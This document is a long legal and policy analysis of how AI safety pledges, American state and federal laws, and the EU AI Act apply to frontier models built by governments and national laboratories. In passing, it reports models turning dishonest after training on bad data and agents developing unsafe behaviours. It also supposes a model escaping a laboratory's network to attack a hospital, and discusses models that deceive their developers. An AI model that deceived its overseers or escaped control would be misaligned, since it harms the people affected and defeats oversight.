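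| D: a firewall in the way | 3 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Total | 32 | | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.190 |

Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives three models credit for one of the three firewall tasks. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.269 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.213, though they remain first and second. Under the stated method, each task is marked as a success or failure. The five tasks in group C could then only produce multiples of 0.2, so the reported scores must include partial credit that the paper does not explain. Liu and colleagues also call ByteDance's Seed-OSS the weakest model, although Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 scored lower.

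None of this is serious in a long technical report, and readers can catch it because the laboratory published its formula and scores. The broader finding has become outdated quickly. No agent completed the hardest chain of machines, but by September OpenAI's Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

The rest of the report focuses more on how models go wrong and what might help. When 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects. A training method meant to make models harder to persuade cut the measured shift in their opinions by up to 62%. Agents that built up their own memories and tools developed unsafe behaviors, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

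None of the 13 models was the laboratory's own, although Intern-S1 had been available for about six months when the evaluation period closed on 31 January 2026. The closest model on the list was from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on which the laboratory had built Intern-S1. Tests of a related model can't measure the effect of Intern-S1's extra training on scientific data, which was the part of its development most likely to have changed its knowledge of chemistry and biology.

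The laboratory has adopted the company practice of evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, and it covers a wider range of risks than many companies do. It has written thresholds and let an outside partner run some of the tests. Its published evaluations are much weaker evidence that it would hold back one of its own models, because in them it acts more like a public testing institute than a developer following its own rules.

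### American testing agreements and the 30-day review

The US government has mostly asked for commitments rather than made them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements provide for testing models before release. MeriTalk reported that the centre had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

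The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing "commercial" systems. A model that Argonne trains for its own scientists is hardly commercial. Genesis-Science-1 might count as commercial, since Arcee is a company and could ask for an agreement. However, neither Arcee nor any national laboratory is among the five partners.

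Even if CAISI did test a model from the Department of Energy, the tester and the developer would both work for the president. The centre may also be moving closer to the White House. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the president's AI plan, but its budget is $15 million.

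A second arrangement came from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency first write a classified benchmark of hacking ability, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. A developer may then ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to R&D World. The order does not require a licence or permit, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

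Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. They do not intend to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. While the government reviews a model, the developer limits its employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.

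The framework does not cover open-weight models, although *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering including them. Unless they are added, the review will not cover Genesis-Science-1, however good at hacking it proves to be.

A closed model trained by a national laboratory could fit the leaked definition. But the arrangement consists of giving the government access to a model, which in this case it would already have. A review might still be worthwhile, because the NSA doesn't automatically know what a contractor in Illinois is training for the Department of Energy. The laboratory would have less incentive to take part, though. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and a federal department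 has little need to win the government's favor.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

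The accord is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". They add that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to.

The accord initially had no deadlines. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, had adopted its charter by mid-October. In December, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should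 have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadlines apply to the six signatories, whether their models are open or closed, but not to Arcee or the Department of Energy. The president also signed the accord, but it gives duties only to companies. Trump compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unlike a constitution, which limits the government, the accord does not restrict the government's own models.

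A public laboratory could copy most of it. Argonne could monitor its training runs, have a separate team check the monitors and hire an outside auditor. The company that operates the laboratory has a board of directors. A ministry or military unit has no board, so it would need another group that can see the reports and doesn't answer to the head of the project. That is hard to arrange, particularly if the reports are classified.

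### Whether a government needs to promise anything

One could reply that this is irrelevant because a government answers to voters. A minister answers to the people who bear a project's risks, whereas a company's directors answer to shareholders, who may gain from risks that other people bear. Legislators can question officials and cut off a project's money, and a government can order its staff to be careful. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes President Biden's 2023 order, for example, as applying mainly to government, not to the private sector. Such an order binds officials more strongly than the Seoul commitments bind OpenAI.

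The argument is reasonable for a public project in a democracy. It is weaker for a model that voters don't know about, and even when they do know, their views only loosely affect government policy. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, as The Straits Times reported, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good. Later that month, Trump promised never to stifle the technology. Public worry did help to produce the accord, which came out of a meeting that Rugaber and colleagues describe as an attempt to address Americans' fears. But voters choose a government for many reasons and only every few years, while a training run can be over in a few months. People in other countries whom the model might harm have no vote.

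The argument also does not apply to the two laboratories that have made commitments, because neither Abu Dhabi nor Shanghai holds elections that could remove its government. If anything, a public promise should matter more there, since it is one of the few things outsiders can use to hold the laboratory to account.

A more serious objection is that a government can easily undo a promise to itself. Biden's order also required companies to share their safety test results with the government. Trump scrapped that requirement, as Axios recalled, without needing a vote in Congress. A president can release the government's own departments from a promise even more easily, because there is no other party to complain of a breach. Companies revise their promises too, but outsiders can penalize them for it.

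Defenders of public pledges accept this but say a pledge is still useful as a standard. Events after the 2023 Bletchley summit give them some support. At the summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access. Computer Weekly then asked the British government, for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, whether voluntary commitments were enough. Without the original promise, withholding a model would have been ordinary commercial secrecy, and the press would have had no failure to report.

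A voluntary commitment works only if people can read it and find out whether the developer kept it. The Seoul commitments meet both conditions, so anyone can notice that a framework from the Technology Innovation Institute is missing. The American review framework does not meet the first. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public would not learn which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. If the government exempted its own models, outsiders could not point to a published promise it had broken.

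When a model is classified, outsiders can't check whether its developer kept a promise, even if the promise is public. A defence ministry could publish an excellent framework and then ignore it while training a model in secret, and critics would have no facts to compare with the framework. The promise would be worth more if it included something outsiders could check without seeing the model, such as which body tested the model and when the tests ended.

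## How American statutes define the developer they regulate

California and New York have made parts of AI companies' safety frameworks compulsory. Both laws place their duties on a "frontier developer", so whether they bind a government depends on how they define that term and on whether a state may regulate the federal government at all. A federal agency is almost certainly not bound by either law, but it is much less clear whether a private contractor that runs a federal laboratory is. The laws do cover a small company that trains a model in partnership with the government, but they impose only their lightest duties on it.

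### Who counts as a person

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The California law took effect in January 2026, and the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

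New York's definition of "person" includes individuals, partnerships, companies, corporations and committees, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. The definition therefore plainly excludes state agencies and federal departments such as the Department of Energy, and a lawyer would struggle to argue that "corporation" covers a government-owned one.

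The RAISE Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed computing project, and accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. These exemptions are better evidence that the state wanted to protect academic research than that it meant to regulate agencies. They could suggest that the legislature thought "person" included public bodies, since it would not need to exempt a body the law did not cover. But Empire AI's members include private universities such as Columbia and Cornell as well as public ones, and without the exemption the consortium might be covered as an association.

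California's law is less clear because SB 53 does not define "person". The omission is odd, since SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained the list that New York now uses. Most of SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code, whose general definitions do not include "person". The code's chapter on unfair competition defines the word to cover corporations, firms and "other organizations of persons", but that definition applies only to that chapter.

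When a statute doesn't say whether "person" includes the government, courts presume that it does not. The leading modern case is *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). A former employee of Vermont's environmental agency accused it of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federal grants. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring cases against "any person" who cheats the federal government. The Supreme Court held that a state was not such a person. Courts can set the presumption aside if a statute's text or history shows that the legislature meant to include governments. In *Stevens*, the text suggested the opposite, because another part of the Act expressly included states in its own definition of "person".

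The Court applied the same rule to a federal body in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A company had accused the Postal Service of infringing its patent on handling undeliverable mail. The Service tried to have the patent cancelled through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner, but the Court held that the Service was not a "person" under the statute and could not use the procedure. The presumption worked against the agency here, which suggests that it is a rule about what the word means and not only a way of protecting governments.

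California courts apply a similar presumption. In *PETA v. California Milk Producers Advisory Board* (2005), an animal-rights group challenged advertisements that promised cheese from happy cows. A state appeal court held that the board, a public body, was not a "person" that the group could sue under the unfair competition law.

*Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006) is closer to the situation of a contractor-operated laboratory, because it involved private corporations doing public work with public money. Families accused several charter schools of taking public funds while providing little teaching, and they also sued the school districts that had authorised the schools. The California Supreme Court held that the districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law, but that the private corporations operating the schools were, even though charter schools belong to the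 public school system.

But California's version of the presumption excludes public bodies from a statute's general words only when covering them would interfere with the government's sovereign powers. In *Flournoy v. State* (1962), for example, the court let relatives sue the state under a wrongful-death statute that mentioned only a "person". Publishing a short report about a model would hardly interfere with the University of California's work, so a court might hold that the reporting requirement covers the university.

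This could become a practical question, because SB 53 also plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, and gives it no exemption like Empire AI's. The Labor Code provides some evidence that the legislature did not mean to cover the university. Section 1106 expressly extends the state's general whistleblower protections to employees of the state, its cities and the University of California. SB 53's own whistleblower rules, which begin in the next section, 1107, mention no public employers. Even so, I doubt a court would find the question easy.

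There is much less doubt that California's law excludes federal agencies. Covering them would raise a constitutional problem, and courts prefer to read statutes to avoid such problems.

The definitions also affect foreign governments. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is a government body, so New York's law would not cover it even if it offered a frontier model to customers in Manhattan. It is less clear whether the law covers a company owned by a foreign state, because such a company is arguably not nongovernmental. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law, unlike SB 53, applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. SB 53 may therefore reach developers elsewhere.

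### Revenue and "lawful activity of the federal government"

Even if a public body counted as a person, most of the duties would not apply to it. Both laws impose the heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, summarise their risk assessments in transparency reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

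Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a model. The report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a few other facts, but no test results. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also requires it to protect employees who report serious dangers, while New York has no equivalent rule.

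The penalties follow the same division. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. New York's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but neither statute sets a fine for it.

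A revenue threshold is a sensible way to exempt start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of a government's resources. Most agencies rely on appropriations, but some also earn revenue. The Department of Energy, for example, sells billions of dollars of hydroelectric power a year through the Bonneville Power Administration. Neither law defines "gross revenues", so a lawyer could argue that the department meets the threshold, although it would be strange for its duties for an AI model to depend on its electricity sales.

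New York's original law avoided this problem because it identified large developers by what they spent on computing. Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. California could still move away from that test. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The aim is for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits a public laboratory with a large budget even if it has no customers.

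Both laws also exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion narrows the risks the laws cover but does not exempt federal agencies as developers. It also leaves in place the duties that do not depend on catastrophic risk, including the basic transparency report and the duty to report a loss of control that causes death or injury.

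The scope of the exclusion for lawful federal activity is uncertain. The laws list unsupervised cyberattacks among the dangers, but the exclusion clearly applies when an intelligence agency lawfully uses a model to attack a foreign network without supervising each step. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model escapes from a federal laboratory and attacks a hospital, because the training was lawful federal activity but the government did not choose the attack.

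The narrower reading, under which the hospital attack still counts, fits the text better. The neighbouring exclusions cover information that people could easily find elsewhere and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Unlike the hospital attack, these are cases where the frontier model is not the real source of the danger.

### Intergovernmental immunity

If California amended SB 53 to cover federal agencies, the amendment would almost certainly be invalid. The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars a state from regulating the federal government directly unless Congress has clearly allowed it. It also bars a state from discriminating against the federal government or the people who work with it. The doctrine comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law.

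*Hancock v. Train* (1976) shows how clearly Congress must consent before states can regulate federal facilities. Kentucky required permits for sources of air pollution, but federal facilities in the state, including army bases and a uranium enrichment plant, refused to apply. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to comply with state pollution requirements to the same extent as anyone else, but the Supreme Court held that this did not clearly oblige them to obtain state permits. Congress later broadened the Act and has waived immunity in several other environmental laws, but it has passed no similar waiver for AI.

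The immunity can also protect a contractor. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a worker fell from a scaffold at a uranium plant in Ohio that the federal government owned and a private company operated. He applied for the extra compensation Ohio gives workers who are injured because their employer broke a state safety rule, and Ohio's courts ordered the state's industrial commission to consider his claim. The Supreme Court explained that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation even when a private contractor does the work. But it let his claim proceed because a 1936 federal statute allowed states to apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property.

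The Supreme Court has sided with states in other cases. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), it allowed the state to tax private contractors at federal atomic laboratories because the contractors were distinct from the government, even though the government ultimately bore the cost. A general rule that makes federal work more expensive is therefore not automatically invalid.

*United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned Hanford, a former plutonium site where contractors employ most of the clean-up workers. Washington State had made it easier for Hanford's federal contract workers, but not for other workers, to claim compensation for illnesses. The Court unanimously struck the law down because the 1936 statute let the state apply its ordinary compensation rules but did not clearly permit rules that singled out the federal government's contractors.

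A state can therefore do little to close the gap for federal AI. A general law cannot directly regulate a federal agency, and a law aimed only at national laboratories would discriminate against them. SB 53 does not discriminate in this way, because it treats a contractor like any other developer.

For a contractor in California, the most relevant appeals court decision may be *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014). The Department of Energy had hired Boeing to clean up radioactive contamination at the Santa Susana laboratory near Los Angeles, and California imposed its own clean-up standards there. The federal appeals court for the western states held that California was directly regulating federal work by dictating how Boeing should do it. A state may have much more freedom to regulate how a contractor pays its taxes than how it does the work the government hired it to do.

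### One model at Livermore, three developers

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, designs nuclear weapons and has one of the world's fastest supercomputers. If someone trained a general-purpose model there with 8 × 10^25 operations, then added 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, both state laws would count the later stage. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier model. The legal requirements would then depend on whose staff did the training.

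In the simplest case, federal employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees Livermore, train the model themselves. The agency is probably not a "person" under SB 53 and probably has no relevant revenue, and at least some of the risks come from lawful federal activity. Even if California won all three arguments, *Hancock* would prevent the state from enforcing the law against the agency.

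New York's law would not apply to a model that stayed in California. If the agency sent a copy to Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, the model would be operating in New York, and the law could apply. But the agency, as a governmental body, would still not be a "person", so it would have no duties under either law. This is the most certain of the three answers.

**The contractor.** Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, a private company whose partners include Bechtel and the University of California, runs the laboratory and employs most of its staff. A limited liability company counts as a person under New York's list, and *Wells* suggests that it does under California's law too. So the contractor is a frontier developer if its staff train the model.

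The contractor is probably a large developer. The government pays well over $500 million a year for the laboratory's work, although the contractor could argue that money to cover the laboratory's costs is not its own revenue. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning those who control the contractor or share a controller with it. Bechtel's revenue would easily be enough, but it might not count, because it is not obvious that any one partner in a joint venture controls the venture.

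A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. The Department of Energy might count as a third party when the contractor hands it the model, but if the department owned the weights from the start, the contractor has arguably not made anything available to it. A model that never leaves the laboratory needs no transparency report, though a large developer would still have to assess the risks of internal use.

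SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if Livermore's contract forbids the release of classified information, that term would override a duty to publish it. The law separately allows redactions for national security. Neither provision would excuse the contractor from reporting an incident that it could describe without revealing secrets. The RAISE Act permits similar redactions but has no clause about federal contracts.

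Immunity is the contractor's best defence. Livermore is a federal facility performing a federal function, so *Goodyear* and *Boeing* both support that defence. Requiring a framework that governs when the laboratory may use its own model comes close to regulating how the government does weapons research, and a court would probably block that requirement. California could reply that SB 53 sets no technical standard and, unlike Kentucky's permit rules, requires nobody's permission. That reply is stronger for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which let the laboratory carry on with its work.

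New York has a weaker argument for its rule that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. If Brookhaven's private contractor ran Livermore's model and counted as the model's developer, this requirement would look much like the permits in *Hancock*.

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue trains the model under a partnership with the Department of Energy. The start-up is clearly a person, and clearly not a large developer unless a bigger company controls it. It therefore owes only the lighter duties: the basic transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

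Immunity is a weak defence if the company trains the model in its own data centre and plans to sell it. The defence is stronger if the company uses Livermore's computers on a task the department has set. The department could also include a secrecy term in the partnership agreement that strictly conflicts with the company's reporting duties. California has in effect let federal officials remove some of its protections through such terms.

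| Duty under SB 53 | Agency | Livermore's contractor | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Probably not, because of immunity | No, revenue too low |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | No | Probably not, because of immunity | No, revenue too low |
| Publish a basic transparency report on deployment | No | Uncertain | Yes, unless the federal contract conflicts |
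| Report critical safety incidents | No | Uncertain | Yes, unless the federal contract conflicts |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Uncertain | Yes, unless the federal contract conflicts |
| Pay civil penalties for a breach | No | Only if it is a large developer and the duty applies | No |

Some of these answers could change on a federal enclave, which is federal property where state laws passed after the federal government took jurisdiction generally do not apply. Whether this rule exempts Livermore depends on how and when the government acquired each part of the site.

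The definition is also unclear when the laboratory adapts a model that someone else trained. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and Livermore's contractor adds 2 × 10^25. The law includes the original run in the total, so the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the contractor used less than a fifth of the total. The text does not settle whether the company's operations also count as the contractor's, and if they do not, the model has no frontier developer.

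A president could also use the Defense Production Act to order a private company to train a model. The company would remain a person with all its usual duties, but the Act protects companies from penalties for what they do to comply with such an order. So California could not fine the company for failing to publish something that the order required it to keep secret.

### The federal bills

Congress can regulate federal agencies and their contractors directly, without the constitutional problem that states face, so a federal statute is the most reliable way to cover a model at Livermore. None of the three main bills before Congress has become law.

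The original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. "Entity" is broader than "person", and the presumption in *Stevens* does not apply to it in the same way. A national laboratory that offered its model to users across the country might well qualify.

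The bill's definitions do not exempt security work, but their reference to commerce could exclude some of it. The bill covers a model only if someone makes it available or uses it in interstate or foreign commerce, and a classified model that runs on a guarded military network is arguably not in commerce. The bill also copies the states' exclusion for risks from lawful federal activity.

Its higher tiers depend on both spending and revenue over the previous three years. A large developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion. A government project could meet the spending threshold, but the revenue threshold would still exclude most public bodies. A national laboratory that qualified as an ordinary frontier developer would have to issue transparency reports and report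 incidents, but it would not have to hire an independent verifier, as a very large developer must.

Incident reporting would be more useful under the July bill than under the state laws. California and New York require developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although they separately cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July bill covers any loss of control. If a model escaped from Livermore's network and harmed nobody, the laboratory might have to report it under the federal bill but not under state law.

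The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no exemption for agencies or security work either. It describes a power for the commerce secretary to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be awkward to use inside the government, because suspending Livermore's model, if it qualified, would mean one cabinet member ordering another to stop.

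This power would also be the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. Read literally, this would require the energy secretary to go through the commerce secretary to halt a training run in an Energy Department laboratory because it was dangerous. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and were more likely thinking only of private developers.

Other evidence supports that view. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes the Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin describing the bill as focusing "only on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the committees on energy and commerce and on science, but not to those that oversee the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A referral is weak evidence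 of what a bill means, but a bill that aimed to regulate military models would normally also go to the armed services committee.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. This would have removed any state duties Livermore's contractor now has. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revised bill nor its two rivals would override stronger state laws.

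Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of those rivals, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Even if its definition of a developer included public laboratories, this requirement would do little about a model that a government never intended to release.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act seems better suited to government models, because testing would take place before internal deployment as well as before public release. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. They describe both bills as rules for companies and do not mention federal agencies or classified work. One added sentence could extend either bill to government models by including federal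 agencies and the contractors that run their laboratories in the definition of a developer.

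## How European and Chinese law treat public developers

The EU AI Act regulates "providers", a term that includes public bodies, so Europe has no counterpart to the American argument over whether an agency is a "person". The term covers any individual, company or "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose AI model, or pays someone else to develop it, and then puts it on the market under its own name. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers kept that wording when they revised the Act in July 2026. Chinese law also reaches public institutions, but its main rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and do not apply to most research.

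In Europe, a ministry that pays a company to train a model and then releases it under the ministry's name is the provider, even if none of its staff worked on the training. Who is legally responsible for a model can therefore depend on the name it is released under, which matters for laboratories that rely on contractors.

Suppose a laboratory owned by an Italian ministry trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it. Like any provider, it must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because the model is above 10^25 operations, the Act also presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains the extra duties. The laboratory must:

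- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it
- evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and other systemic risks
- assess and reduce those risks, including any that arise during development
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

A company would have the same duties. The Act has no revenue threshold for them, so public funding does not exempt the laboratory. To be exempt, it would have to fit one of the Act's exclusions.

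### National security and military use

Article 2(3) protects EU member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body carries out the work. It also excludes AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The second part refers only to AI systems. In the Act, a model is one component of a system, which also needs other components, such as a user interface. The neighbouring exclusions for research cover "AI systems or AI models", so the military exclusion, read literally, does not cover models. On that reading, the Italian laboratory would still have its duties as a model provider if it sold only the model's weights to a defence ministry.

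That would be a strange result, because the Act would exempt a targeting system while regulating the model inside it. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations and may not have adjusted the older clause. The gap probably makes little difference to an EU government, since the first part of Article 2(3) protects national security work as a whole. It matters more to a foreign government, because that part protects only member states. A foreign military laboratory that supplied a model on its own to European customers would have to rely on the clause about systems.

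The word "exclusively" is a bigger obstacle, because a general-purpose model can do both civilian and military work, so a laboratory has to control what people use it for. The Act's *Recital 24*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains the rules for dual-use systems. The Act applies to any system supplied for both military and civilian purposes. If a military system is later used for civilian work, even temporarily, whoever uses it that way must make it comply. If an army uses a civilian system, the Act does not cover the army's use.

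For example, the laboratory might train a model for the Italian army's cyber unit, and the tax authority might borrow it two years later to look for fraud. The tax authority would then have to bring the system into compliance. It could add safeguards and test the system, but it could not go back and assess the risks of a training run that had already finished, and the training records might still be secret.

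EU court rulings also limit how far governments can use national security to avoid EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), campaigners challenged French rules that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications for the security services. The Court of Justice held that EU law applied because the state had imposed the duty on private companies. In *Commission v Poland* (2020), it held that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic could not refuse to take in asylum seekers simply by invoking security.

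Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the first ruling because it excludes security work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since the Court was interpreting a directive on electronic privacy and lawmakers may be free to write a broader exclusion into a different law. Even if it succeeded, it would least affect a ministry that trained a model with its own staff and computers, because the Court accepted that EU law does not reach purely governmental security work. It would have more effect on a project that depended on a contractor.

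The Court also distinguishes national security, which concerns serious threats to the basic structures of a state, from public security, which includes more general and permanent dangers such as ordinary crime. Border control and policing will often count as public security, to which the Act applies. But it is hard to tell in advance which category an activity falls into, especially when the same agency does both kinds of work.

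### Research models

Public laboratories have a better claim than most companies to the research exclusion. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model built only to study how language models learn could qualify, but one that also answers questions from the public has a second purpose.

The EU AI Act does not define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, turns to the EU's chemicals law for a definition. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it puts product development in a separate category. Pistillo derives two tests from this, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate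 flaw, to see whether safety training removes it, would pass both. Improving the training methods for a company's next product would fail the purpose test.

A test based on size works poorly for national laboratories, because they exist partly to do science that is too large for anyone else. Pistillo concedes this and mentions the Large Hadron Collider. A test based on purpose is better but also hard to apply, since a discovery about learning can become part of a commercial model within months.

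Even a genuine research project may lose the AI Act's research exclusion when it publishes its model. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue that Article 2(6) covers using a model in research but may not cover posting it on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Publication could count as placing the model on the market, even if nobody pays for it.

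The main reply is that placing a model on the market requires a "commercial activity", which university research is not. Wernick and Meding answer that EU product law interprets this phrase broadly. Under the Commission's guide to that law, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly and with what intentions someone supplies a product, and a non-profit body can act commercially. Wernick and Meding add that the Act's definition of a provider would hardly mention public authorities if they could never act commercially. This inference is fair but limited, because even on a narrow reading of "commercial activity", the definition would cover authorities that sell their models.

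Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish a model without an interface, restrict it to research use and make users agree to that restriction. They admit that this works poorly for general-purpose models, so it would give a public laboratory with a frontier-scale model little protection.

### Models that never reach the market

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before anyone places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The Commission says that some duties begin during development, including the duty to notify it about a large training run, but it describes these as duties for models intended for the market. A government that used 10^26 floating-point operations to train a model, tested it, and never released it or put it into service would therefore probably have no duties to the Commission.

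The position is less clear if the government uses the model. Imagine that the Italian ministry builds its model into an assistant for its own staff. The argument for applying the Act has three steps:

1. The model and its interface together form an AI system.
2. The ministry puts that system into service, because the Act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union" and does not mention commerce.
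3. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service.

The recital makes an exception for purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights, but according to the Commission's explanation, the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Pistillo finds this argument persuasive, partly because the alternative would regulate weak internal systems but not the strongest internal models. The third step is weak, however, because a recital can help a court interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3 still ties market placement to commercial activity. A ministry that uses its own model to plan hospital budgets is not obviously engaged in commercial activity.

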